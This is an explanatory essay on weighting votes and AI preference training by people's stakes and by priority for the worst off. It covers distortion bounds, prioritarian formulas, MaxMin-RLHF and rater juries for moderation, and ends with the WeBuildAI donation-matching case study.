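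The proof relies on the fact that a person with 100 points at stake has the same effect on a weighted vote, and on total welfare, as 100 people with the same ranking and 1 point each. Guarantees proved by assuming equal stakes therefore still hold when stakes differ, if votes are weighted by stake on the same measure. The assumption is plainly false in the housing vote, but weights make the guarantees usable there. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) confirms that the square root of m is the best possible growth rate under the usual version of the assumption, in which everyone's scores have the same total.

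It would be hard to tell renters that they lost their homes in a lottery. An AI assistant that answers the same kind of question thousands of times is in a better position to use a lottery, because it can vary its answers so that each option comes up in the right proportion.

Procaccia's *Working Papers* page lists the paper by Flanigan and colleagues as an unpublished manuscript from 2024, and Flanigan's *Publications* page links only to a preprint. The proofs for plurality are short enough to check by hand.

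### When stakes are only roughly right

Flanigan and colleagues also prove that rough estimates of stakes are still useful. If a developer overestimates some people's stakes relative to others' by up to a factor of δ, the ratio between the best possible total and the total the rule achieves is at most δ times what it would have been with accurate stakes. Misestimating everyone's stakes by the same factor makes no difference, because only relative weights matter.

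Suppose the developer in the housing vote estimated that each renter had only 25 points at stake. That estimate would be too low by a factor of 4, but the proposal would still pass by 250 to 90. With an estimate of 8 points, which is too low by a factor of 12.5, the proposal would fail by 80 to 90. The loss would then be a factor of about 11, just inside the limit.

The guarantee supports weighting by stakes over ignoring them, which could make the loss unlimited, but it gives less support to any particular set of weights. An error of a factor of 3 may not affect the result of the housing vote but may change the result of a closer one, so a developer should rerun a vote with the lowest and highest plausible stakes before relying on the result.

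### What equal votes cost

Azrieli measures how much welfare a group usually loses by counting votes equally, which worst cases don't show. His measure is the share of expected welfare lost by using the best rule that treats all votes alike instead of the best rule of any kind. In his main model, people choose between two options, and each person independently prefers the first with the same probability, regardless of their stake.

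The loss from weighting everyone equally is zero if everyone has the same stake, and it never falls as stakes become more unequal. It is highest when each person is equally likely to prefer either option. When a landslide is likely, equal weights and stake-based weights usually pick the same winner, so the loss is smaller.

The loss from equal votes is greatest when a single person has everything at stake. With three voters, she gets her way three times out of four, because she loses only if both of the others vote against her. Azrieli sets the zero point at the result of a coin toss, so winning three times in four is worth half as much as always winning, and the loss is 50%. It rises to about 92% with 101 voters and 99% with 10,000. A loss near 100% means that equal votes are hardly better for her than a coin toss, not that they destroy nearly all of the group's welfare.

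In a less extreme case of the model, 20 people have 10 points each at stake, 80 people have 1 point each, and everyone is equally likely to prefer either option. Giving everyone an equal vote then loses about 39% of the achievable welfare.

In Azrieli's model, when some people are more likely than others to prefer the first option, making stakes more equal can increase the welfare loss, unless the stakes are equalized among people who are equally likely to prefer that option. This limits how well his results apply to cases like the housing vote, where renters and owners want opposite things. He also measures stakes by willingness to pay, so his welfare totals give more weight to rich people's preferences.

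A developer who can't use fractional weights may still be able to choose who votes. *Optimal enfranchisement* (Fleurbaey and Lojkine, 2026) shows that, if every pattern of opinions across people is equally likely, it is best to give the vote only to those with the highest stakes, and to fewer people when stakes are more concentrated. Even weights this crude can achieve most of the welfare that exact ones would. In the example of the 100 people, giving one vote each to the 20 with large stakes and none to the other 80 loses about 3.5% of the achievable welfare, compared with 39% when everyone votes.

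However, this leaves 80 people affected by the decision without any say, which is hard to reconcile with respecting them. It also works only because they have so little at stake. Giving each of them a small weight would achieve slightly more welfare and exclude nobody.

Rules that treat everyone alike can sometimes respond to stakes too. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, study rules in which people report how strongly they feel and the result doesn't depend on who made which report. Such a rule can do better than counting votes when there are three people, but not when there are two. In their example, two people are each equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100 from a reform, and a third is equally likely to gain or lose 1. The best rule that only counts votes requires unanimity and achieves an expected welfare of about 2.6. A rule that also approves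 the reform when the reports are 10, 10 and −1 achieves 5.

That rule would be hard to defend in public. To stop people from gaining by lying, it also has to approve the reform if all three report that they would lose 100. It relies on everyone knowing exactly how likely each report is. Azrieli and colleagues note that such rules stop working if honesty must be each person's best choice whatever others report. Openly unequal weights are simpler, and the people they affect can at least see and challenge them.

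### Weight is not power

Suppose one person has one vote and three others have two votes each. A majority of the seven votes is four. Any two of the three larger voters can reach four without her, and she and one of them can reach only three. Her vote never changes the outcome, although she has a seventh of the total weight.

The *Banzhaf index* measures this kind of power based on how many coalitions a voter can turn from losing to winning (Aziz and Paterson, 2008, *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games*). For each voter, there are eight possible combinations of other people who might support a proposal. Each of the three larger voters can change the outcome in four of those combinations, while the person with one vote can't change it in any.

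The proportionality principle says that power should be proportional to stakes, which seems to be a problem for weighted votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that the weights should be proportional instead, because the theorem is about weights. They also note that power can't be divided finely in a small group. With two voters, either one has all the power or they share it equally.

Their answer is right about a single decision. If the weights match the stakes, the person with one vote has 1 point at stake and the other three have 2 each. Whenever those three disagree, the two on one side have 4 points at stake against 2 on the other, so her single point shouldn't change the result. But if the same four people make a hundred decisions with the same weights, she influences none of them, and it would be misleading to tell her that she has a seventh of the say.

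Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the difference between weight and power matters much less in large electorates. This assumes that people vote independently. In the admissions example, the low-income students have about 71% of the weight, and if they all vote the same way, the other 80 students have no power over that question. A developer should therefore check power as well as weight when a few people or a few blocs decide, particularly if the same ones decide repeatedly.

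Calculating the Banzhaf index exactly can take too long when there are many different weights. Aziz and Paterson show that it becomes manageable if there are only a few distinct weights, however many voters there are. Sorting people into three or four levels of stake therefore makes the calculation practical, and suits the rough estimates a developer is likely to have.

### Adding weights to preference training

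A developer can weight raters in preference training by multiplying each comparison's contribution to the training loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = − Σ wᵢ × log [ e^u(chosen) / (e^u(chosen) + e^u(rejected)) ]

Here wᵢ is the weight of the rater who made the comparison, and the sum covers all comparisons. Standard training sets every wᵢ to 1.

Suppose an assistant advises the city on the housing proposal, and all 100 residents compare an answer that recommends building with one that recommends against it. For a single pair of answers, the loss is smallest when the fitted probability equals the weighted share of raters who chose each answer. With equal weights, the fitted probability for building is 10 / 100, or 10%. With a weight of 100 for renters and 1 for owners, it is 1,000 / 1,090, or about 92%. The score of the answer that recommends building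 moves from 2.2 points below the other answer's score to 2.4 points above it, so training pushes the assistant towards recommending building.

Unequal label counts can distort these weights. If each owner submits 20 labels and each renter only 5, the fitted probability drops to about 74%, because raters who submit more labels have more influence. Dividing each rater's weight by the number of labels she submits brings it back to 92%.

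Large weights also make the result depend on a few people. Each renter who clicks the wrong answer lowers the fitted probability by about 9 percentage points. Recruiting 100 renters and giving each a weight of 10 would be better, because it keeps the total at 1,000 but reduces the effect of one wrong click to about 1 point. Forgetting to lower the weight after recruiting the extra renters would be another way to count stakes twice, and would raise the fitted probability to 99%.

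As in any vote with several options, a single weight per rater can't reflect how a rater's stake varies with the options being compared. The developer can replace wᵢ with a weight for each rater and each comparison, but this requires a stake for every pair of answers, and probably a model to estimate most of those stakes.

Changing the training method may also help. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other policy. NLHF achieves the best possible distortion, about half of β, where β again describes how consistently people choose the option with the higher utility. RLHF does worse, and its distortion can be unlimited if the developer doesn't draw the answers in each comparison independently from the same source.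 The paper leaves open whether a little extra information could reduce distortion below the limit for NLHF. Information about stakes is an obvious candidate, since it makes the difference in the housing vote.

### When the raters are not the people affected

All of this assumes that the renters and owners do the rating, but as Bachmann and colleagues observe, the people with a stake in an AI system typically don't label its training data. A contractor in another country is unaffected by what Cambridge decides, so a weight based on the contractor's own stake would be zero. If every rater is in that position, the whole training loss is zero and the model learns nothing.

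The developer could instead ask ten contractors to answer as the renters would and give each of them a renter's weight of 100. But each label would record only what a contractor believes renters want, even though its weight is based on how much the decision matters to a renter. Wrong guesses would also get the same large weight as correct ones. If six of the ten guess correctly and other raters represent the owners perfectly, the fitted probability for building falls from 92% to 55%. If only five guess correctly, it falls to 46% and the assistant recommends against building.

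Ratings from a chatbot's own users are better in one respect, because the person who asked a question usually has a stake in the answer, but they still leave out non-users. If a screening model rejects a job applicant, she never gets to rate its output, and changing the weight on the employer's ratings can't supply her view.

The best solution is to recruit raters from the people the answers affect, at least for questions where stakes differ widely. When that isn't possible, a developer can ask a small sample of affected people the same questions and measure how often the contractors guess their answers correctly. Contractors who do little better than chance shouldn't represent anyone with a large weight. They can still rate answers when everyone wants the same thing, such as a summary that includes the main point.

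## Giving extra weight to the worst off and the vulnerable

A person's stake is how much a decision would change their life, not how good their life is. If a rich person and a poor person each stand to lose 10 points of welfare, weighting by stake treats them alike. Many people would give the poor person more weight, and many would also give more to anyone who couldn't recover from the loss. Being badly off and being unable to recover are separate reasons for extra weight, and a developer who calls both groups "vulnerable" can easily confuse them.

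### The most affected, the worst off and the least able to recover

Suppose a bank wants its fraud model to freeze suspicious accounts sooner. The table gives invented welfare scores for three customers. The model would wrongly freeze Grace's and Nina's accounts.

| | Welfare now | Welfare after the change | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 100 | 64 | Her business would lose its largest contract |
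| Hugo | 4 | 4.41 | Very ill and poor, and slightly safer from scams |
| Nina | 49 | 36 | Has a steady job but no savings, and would miss her rent |

Grace has the largest stake, because she loses 36 points. Hugo is the worst off. Nina is the least able to recover, since missing a rent payment could lead to eviction, which would lower her welfare to 16.

Nina's case doesn't need a new principle, because a stake already includes how long a change lasts. If eviction is the likely result, she has 33 points at stake rather than 13. A bank that has counted the eviction shouldn't also multiply her stake for vulnerability, as that would count the same harm twice. But many estimates count only the immediate loss, which gives people without savings too little weight. The bank could also protect Nina without weights, by letting customers pay rent from a frozen account.

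In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren holds that a person's claim to a say grows with the effect on their fundamental interests. This view is also mainly about the size of the stakes. It gives Nina a strong claim whatever her income, because she could lose her home.

Hugo, by contrast, has only 0.41 points at stake, and measuring more carefully won't change that. To give him extra weight, the bank also has to take the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off.

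### The prioritarian formula

That view is called *prioritarianism*. It replaces the sum of everyone's welfare with

f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_N),

where w₁ is the first person's welfare, and so on. The function f is *concave*, which means that it rises with welfare but more and more slowly.

The square root is a simple example. A rise from 4 to 9 adds √9 − √4 = 1 to the total. A rise from 100 to 121 also adds √121 − √100 = 1. The worse-off person's 5 points therefore count as much as the better-off person's 21.

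Other functions give more or less priority. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, describe a family of functions that economists use for incomes. Applied to welfare, it is

f(w) = w^(1−e) / (1 − e),

with the logarithm of w taking its place when e is 1. A larger e gives more priority to the worse off. The table shows how much a very small benefit counts for someone at 4, compared with the same benefit for someone at 100.

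| e | Relative weight of the person at 4 |
|---|---|
| 0 (no priority) | 1 |
| 0.5 (the square root) | 5 |
| 1 (the logarithm) | 25 |
| 2 | 625 |

Prioritarianism needs more information than an ordinary sum of welfare. Adding 100 to everyone's score does not affect a comparison of ordinary totals, but it can change a prioritarian comparison. If the prioritarian total adds up the square roots of people's scores, a rise from 4 to 9 and a rise from 100 to 121 each add 1. After 100 is added to every score, the first rise (now 104 to 109) adds about 0.24 and the second (now 200 to 221) adds about 0.72. A developer therefore has to decide what a welfare of zero means, as well as how much welfare one point represents.

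### Looking only at the worst-off person

The *maximin* rule picks the option that is best for whoever ends up worst off. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a review of ethical principles for AI, lists prioritarianism and maximin as one principle, but the two can lead to opposite choices.

Suppose one person has a welfare of 4 and a thousand others have 9 each. A new policy would raise the first person to 4.1 and lower all the others to 5. The policy is better under maximin, because the lowest welfare rises. A prioritarian who sums the square roots of everyone's welfare rejects it, because the first person's gain adds about 0.02 to the sum and the others' losses subtract about 764.

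Maximin also gives no guidance when the choice doesn't affect the worst-off person. If Hugo's illness kept him at 4 whatever the bank did, maximin would rank freezing Nina's account and leaving it alone as equally good. Prioritarianism gives Hugo's interests extra weight but still counts Nina's.

### Priority in voting weights

Brighouse and Fleurbaey give priority to the worse off by applying a function f to each person's welfare before calculating their stake. A person's voting weight in a choice between x and y is then the absolute difference between f(welfare under x) and f(welfare under y). By the theorem in the previous section, if people vote for the option that is better for them, the winner has the larger prioritarian total, which is the sum of f(welfare) across everyone.

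Suppose a policy would raise one person from 4 to 9 and lower another from 100 to 90. If each person's weight is the size of their gain or loss, the richer person's 10 outweighs the poorer person's 5, and the policy fails. If the weight is instead the change in the square root of each person's level, the poorer person gets 1 and the richer person about 0.51, so the policy passes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that giving poor people more power may seem odd, but point out that older voting systems also tied votes to wealth by excluding people without property, partly on the theory that only taxpayers had a stake in politics. They leave open whether weights based on wealth would be a good remedy in today's unequal societies, though an equal society would have little need for them.

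Angell and Huseby reject giving worse-off people extra voting weight, partly because it may not help them. A badly off voter might support a candidate with mistaken ideas about justice, whose policies make the voter even worse off. The voter would then get more weight at the next election, making the candidate's re-election more likely.

This could happen, and giving more priority would make such mistakes more harmful. But any weighting method that aims at good results has this problem, and better information can reduce it. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe an experiment with 1,060 people in Buenos Aires in which Cruces and colleagues told some participants where they stood in the income distribution. Those who had overestimated their position tended to want more redistribution once they knew the truth.

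Another objection is that priority settles a question people should decide together. People disagree about justice, and Angell and Huseby think the democratic response is to let them vote on it. There would be much less need to vote if everyone already agreed. Weights based on one theory of justice give that theory an advantage before anyone votes, and even people who accept the theory lose the chance to help choose it.

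This objection isn't decisive, because people can also vote on how much priority to give the worst off. As with other weighting rules, each person could have an equal vote, and the winning value of e would then set the weights for particular decisions. This wouldn't satisfy someone who wants every later vote to be held without a theory of justice, but it would give everyone a say in choosing the theory.

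Angell and Huseby's last objection concerns poor people who are barely affected by a decision. In their example, A is exactly as well off as justice requires, and A's life plans depend on the decision. B is barely affected by it but is slightly worse off than he should be. They think Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view gives B the larger stake, which seems wrong.

With the square root, Hugo's change from 4 to 4.41 has a weight of 0.1 and Grace's change from 100 to 64 has a weight of 2, so her vote counts 20 times as much as his. Without priority, it would count about 88 times as much. Priority therefore narrows the gap but is far from reversing it.

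Angell and Huseby reach a different result because they define a stake as the distance between someone's current position and the position justice entitles them to. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula instead measures how far the decision would move the person. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the formula, but it does apply to looser versions of the view, such as giving every low-income voter ten votes on every question.

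Giving very strong priority to the worst off can bring the problem back. If e is 2, Hugo's weight is about four times Grace's, even though he gains 0.41 points and she loses 36. His weight overtakes hers when e is just above 1.5. This requires both an extreme difference in welfare and a high e, and B is only slightly worse off than he should be. A developer should still try cases like Hugo's before choosing a value of e.

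The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. Angell and Huseby accept that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, and that it is plausible to help them first when the gain in autonomy would be the same. They deny that this amounts to a theory of distributive justice, but in practice their view could also give a poor person's vote more weight than a rich person's when both face a similar loss.

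### How much priority do people support?

Surveys confirm that people disagree about priority. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a survey in which Amiel and Cowell asked 620 students in five cities to compare lists of incomes. One question compared (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) with (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). The second list moves one unit of income from the third-poorest person to the second-poorest, which any prioritarian would count as an improvement if the five people are otherwise alike. Only 47% of students agreed with the principle that such transfers are an improvement when they saw numerical examples, and 33% when they read it in words.

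Many of those who disagreed may have cared a lot about poverty. Schokkaert and Tarroux note that the transfer leaves the poorest person further behind the second-poorest. The prioritarian formula does not measure such gaps, because it adds up a separate number for each person. Students were much more likely to approve of a transfer from the richest person to the poorest.

Estimates of e vary widely with the question asked. In Finland, Pirttilä and Uusitalo asked a representative sample whether they would support taxing high earners to help low earners if part of the money were lost on the way. Some were asked about a tax where only €25 of every €100 would reach low earners. The answers implied that the typical person's e was below 0.5. When the researchers instead asked people to choose between two wage distributions, the answers implied an e above 3. For someone with a quarter of another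 person's income, an e below 0.5 means a weight less than twice the other person's, while an e above 3 means a weight more than 64 times as large.

This may be partly because people distrust taxes or favour whatever the question presents as the current situation. The surveys can therefore show how people react to a particular trade-off, but not the correct value of e. A developer should ask people about the actual decision rather than borrow a number from a study of income tax.

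Support for priority is stronger in health care. According to Schokkaert and Tarroux, almost all survey respondents reject adding up years of healthy life without regard to who gets them. Dolan and Tsuchiya estimated an inequality-aversion parameter of 29 for cases where the less healthy groups are also poorer. This means an extra healthy year counts about 21 times as much for a group whose health is 10% worse. Few people would accept that weight if they saw it, which is a good reason to show participants the weights their answers imply before using them.

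### Income weights in government appraisal

Governments have had to choose specific weights despite this disagreement. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, describes how to weight money by income. An analyst divides the median income by the income of the group affected and raises the result to the power of 1.3. Compared with a pound for a household on the median income, a pound counts about 2.5 times as much for a household on half the median and about 0.4 times as much for a household on twice the median.

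Suppose a project costs a household on twice the median income £100 and gives a household on half the median £50. The project loses £50 in cash. With the weights, the cost is about 41 and the benefit about 123, so the project is worthwhile.

In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget allowed similar weights, with a power of 1.4, in a revision of Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. In January 2025 an executive order by President Trump told the office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version. Angell and Huseby's worry about disagreement applies here too, since officials can adopt a theory of fair distribution without a vote and the next administration can drop it just as easily.

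These weights mostly reflect that an extra pound raises a poor person's welfare more than a rich person's. Someone who gives no priority to the worst off can accept them, because they only convert money into welfare. A prioritarian would then apply f to the welfare itself.

A developer can use the method when a system compares amounts of money, such as home-repair grants. Using it on stakes already measured in welfare points would count low income twice. Reporting the totals with and without the weights shows whether the choice of 1.3 or 1.4 decides the result.

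### Choosing a principle without knowing your position

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people who disagree can choose principles fairly by imagining themselves behind a *veil of ignorance*, where they can't favour themselves because they don't know what position they will have in society. Rawls predicted that they would put the worst off first, while Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the overall return. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) suggests that people choosing principles for advanced AI behind the veil might favour equality or priority for the worst off. In a strong version of this priority, an AI system would have to benefit the world's poorest people to count as aligned.

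Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from four fields, some with many more trees than others. Participants earned a bonus for each tree in their own harvest, and an AI assistant could help. In most of the studies, participants believed the other three members were people, but all three were bots.

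Participants chose between two principles for the assistant. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping on the richest fields, or it could help the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Some participants knew their field when they chose, while others chose behind the veil and learned their field afterwards.

An odds ratio above 1 in the table means participants behind the veil were more likely to help the disadvantaged. For example, if 50% of the other participants helped, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did.

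| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles had neutral labels | No significant effect |

The two large studies give the best estimate of the effect's size, because the smaller ones have very wide intervals. Study 5 suggests that wording matters. The veil had no clear effect when the principles were called "Principle A" and "Principle B" and participants saw only charts of the results. But with 235 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

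Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants what they would choose in another round, after moving them to a new field. In study 2, some participants had chosen to help the disadvantaged but would now gain from the other principle. Of these, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Weidinger and colleagues take this as evidence that people continue to endorse choices made behind the veil. But many in the comparison group had probably chosen to help the disadvantaged because they were disadvantaged themselves, so their switching isn't surprising. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping their original choice.

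People seem to have chosen mostly for reasons of fairness. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political views. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have mentioned fairness to justify a choice made for another reason.

The experiments don't show how much priority people want to give the worst off. Weidinger and colleagues call the option of helping the disadvantaged "prioritarian", but describe it in their methods as maximising the lowest outcome. Someone who favoured either the square root or maximin could have picked it. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed principles, such as a guaranteed minimum for everyone combined with the largest possible total. Earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues found support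 for such mixtures.

The four successful studies count as repeats of one another, but the same team ran them all and used the same harvesting task. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel call the work a proof of concept with a fairly small number of participants in the United Kingdom. They add that setting principles for AI also requires democratically legitimate methods. The team told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that it would like to see whether the results hold in other regions and cultures.

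A real developer also knows much less than the participants, who could see that there were four fields with one player on each. *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* criticises the philosopher Lara Buchak's version of the veil, which requires people to know how many members each social class would have under each principle. The paper argues that for some principles nobody could plausibly have this information. Similarly, the developer of a general-purpose assistant can't say how many people will end up badly off under each possible rule.

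### Training a model for the worst-served group

Some researchers have built a kind of maximin into preference training. The problem they address is that average scores can hide repeated failures for smaller groups, as *DARC* (2026) notes. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed a method with two stages:

1. The developer sorts raters into groups and trains a separate reward model for each. An algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains the models on their new groups, and repeats until the groups settle.
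2. While training the chatbot, the developer checks which group's reward is currently lowest and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward. The group can change from one step to the next.

Chakraborty and colleagues showed that a single reward model can predict a minority's preferences poorly. With equal numbers of raters from two groups, the model predicted the first group's preferences correctly 67% of the time and the second group's 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy rose to 72% for that group and fell to 42% for the other.

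They then used three pairs of groups to compare chatbots trained in different ways. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained chatbot's answers over those of the original model. Each cell gives the majority's figure first, then the minority's.

| | Single reward model, 10-to-1 data | Single reward model, even data | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 57.5%, 60.0% |
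| Pair 2 | 54.0%, 46.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% |
| Pair 3 | 56.0%, 45.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 57.8%, 55.6% |

MaxMin raised the minority's figure by 10 to 15 points compared with the single model trained on 10-to-1 data. The majority lost at most about 1 point compared with any of the mixes tested. But the MaxMin models appear to have learned from evenly split data, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. There, the minority gained only 2 to 8 points. The test used 50 instructions, so a difference of 2 points is about one answer. GPT-4 also acted as the raters, so no real minority judged the results.

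The majority's small loss may be larger when the groups' preferences are harder to reconcile. In another of their experiments, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. An assistant that must either mention grant information or leave it out can't satisfy both groups this way.

MaxMin works less well when the minority provides little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that MaxMin brought the minority close to parity with the majority only once the minority made up about 20% of the data. Their alternative learns what all the groups have in common from everyone's data, and only what is distinctive about each group from that group's own data. In a film-review task with a 1% minority, this raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on the true preferences.

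The results were more mixed for maths explanations, where the minority preferred detailed reasoning. With a 5% minority, the new method scored 0.29 and MaxMin 0.14, but MaxMin did slightly better with minorities of 15% and 20%. Mukherjee and colleagues also simulated the groups' preferences, and the scores don't measure what the majority gave up. A developer with very few minority raters might do better to recruit more of them than to choose between the two methods.

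Other methods change the weights during training. *RLHF* (2025), a survey, describes one that keeps raising the weight of whichever group the model currently fits worst, and reports that it narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups by 34% without lowering the average win rate. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) leaves the weights alone and scores each answer relative to other scores from the same preference group. This stops a large group from setting the standard for everyone but, like other forms of normalisation, can remove real differences in how much is at stake for each group.

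These methods give priority to the *worst-served* group, the one whose preferences the model satisfies least, which is not necessarily the group that is worst off. The worst-served group could be wealthy lawyers who dislike the chatbot's style, while low-income students who are happy with most of its answers are far worse off. To give priority to the worst off, a developer would need information about people's lives as well as their ratings.

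A developer can't identify the worst-served group from ratings alone, because the ratings don't show how one group's scores compare with another's. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves every prediction unchanged, but it could turn the worst-served group into the best-served one. The developer can reduce this problem by measuring each group's improvement over the same starting model, but still has to assume that a point of improvement means the same in every group.

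### Raters whom a harmful text targets

Content moderation raises a similar problem, because the people a text insults may be a small share of those who rate it. Suppose ten people rate a post that mocks wheelchair users, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). Nine give it a 1, and the only wheelchair user gives it a 5. The average is 1.4, so the post stays up. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points to the same risk with age. Older adults can have distinct views about texts on ageing, but most crowd workers are younger, so a majority vote hides those views.

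Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a model that predicts how each rater would rate a text and which group the text targets, then combines the two to estimate how members of that group would rate it. The model was 22% better than the baseline at predicting individual ratings and 33% better at predicting how much raters would disagree. Asking raters about their experiences online could replace some of the demographic questions, which would make the method less intrusive.

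*Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer specify a jury, for example one with more women and Black members for a model that detects online harassment. The system then predicts how jurors with those characteristics would rate each text. In the study, practitioners chose diverse juries, which changed 14% of the classifications.

Both methods are closer to weighting by stake than to prioritarianism. A wealthy wheelchair user gets more influence over the post than a poor person whom it doesn't target, because it targets her. The weights can also change from one text to the next, as they should when different texts affect different people.

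People whose posts the system removes also have a stake, because they lose a chance to speak, and they may belong to a minority too. If a group uses a slur for itself, a jury that considers only how offensive the word is could silence the people it is supposed to protect. The jury should therefore include people whose posts are at risk of removal, and the developer should check how often the system wrongly removes posts by members of the targeted group.

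Predicting people's ratings also doesn't give them a say in the decision. Fleisig and colleagues estimate what members of a group would think, but those members may disagree with one another or with the estimate. When an uncertain prediction would decide whether a post stays up, the developer should ask some of the people the post targets what they think.

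## A donation-matching algorithm with unequal votes

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers spent a year helping 412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, design an algorithm in which some groups' votes count for more than others'. The charity collects surplus food from shops and canteens and sends it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Like the content-moderation systems in the previous section, the algorithm predicts how people would vote, but here the people it represents helped to build the predictions.

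When a donor calls, a dispatcher picks a recipient organisation and a volunteer drives the food there. On busy days each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whichever organisation was convenient, such as one that had recently received food and came to mind. As a result, 20% of recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

The charity wanted to spread donations more fairly, but different solutions could hurt different groups. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves driving but favours better-off neighbourhoods. Sending it to needier places can mean longer drives for volunteers and more work for the staff who recruit them.

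### Building a model of each person's view

The researchers recruited 3 staff members, 8 people from recipient organisations, 6 volunteers and 6 donors. They built a model of each participant's views in up to three steps:

1. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, number of clients, local poverty and income, access to fresh food, and recent donations. An algorithm then estimated how much each factor mattered to that participant.
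2. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, for example by giving points for a high poverty rate or a short drive.
3. The researchers showed participants both models, including cases where the two disagreed, and asked which one represented them better. Of the 15 people who got this far, 10 chose the model based on comparisons and 5 chose their own rule.

The two methods could give different results for the same person. One staff member's scoring rule favoured poor areas, but when she compared organisations, she thought about daily operations and favoured short drives. She chose the model based on comparisons because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Her model later received about 15% of the votes, so the choice between methods may have changed some matches.

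### The Borda count

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the eligible organisations. The system combines the rankings with the Borda count, which gives an organisation one point for every organisation ranked below it. The system multiplies the points from each participant's ranking by that participant's share of the votes before adding them up.

The researchers chose this rule partly because predicted rankings contain mistakes. When they tested the comparison-based models on 50 new questions, the models matched participants' answers between 56% and 94% of the time. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019), several of the same researchers proved that the Borda count is likely to pick the same winner from predicted rankings as from people's true ones. They also proved that a large family of rules based on majorities between pairs of options lacks this property.

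### How 23 participants shared 100 votes

The researchers asked participants whether every group's opinion should count equally. All but one said that a group's weight should depend on its role. The researchers averaged the weights that participants proposed, used the averages to divide 100 votes among the groups, and split each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Participants | Votes | Votes per participant |
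|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

A staff member's vote therefore counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's. With one vote per participant, the staff would have had 13% of the votes and the recipient organisations 35%.

Participants based these weights more on role and knowledge than on stakes. Of the 15 who proposed weights, 13 gave the staff the most because the staff run the service and know the whole system. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the least because donors are no longer involved once the food leaves their doors, which is closer to a judgement about stakes.

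Greater knowledge justifies greater weight only when everyone wants the same outcome, and these groups only partly did. Lee and colleagues treat each vote as a judgement about what benefits society, not what benefits the voter. Every group favoured needier organisations and put distance among its three most important factors. But the staff gave much more weight to travel time and the date of the last donation than to anything else, while the other groups spread their weights more evenly. Knowing the logistics helps someone predict how long a drive will take, but it isn't enough to decide how much extra driving is worthwhile to reach a poorer neighbourhood.

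The way participants set the weights is easier to defend than the weights. Averaging the proposals gave everyone who made one an equal say over the weighting rule, as Kolodny's objection to unequal power requires. However, it gave no say to people outside the study.

### What happened in the simulation

The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

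| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the areas served | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

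The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to poor areas, without making drives longer. This suggests that the dispatchers' habits were making the charity's deliveries less fair and less efficient than they could have been. The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or didn't take a given type of food, but it assumed that the chosen organisation would accept the donation and that a volunteer would make the trip. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in practice.

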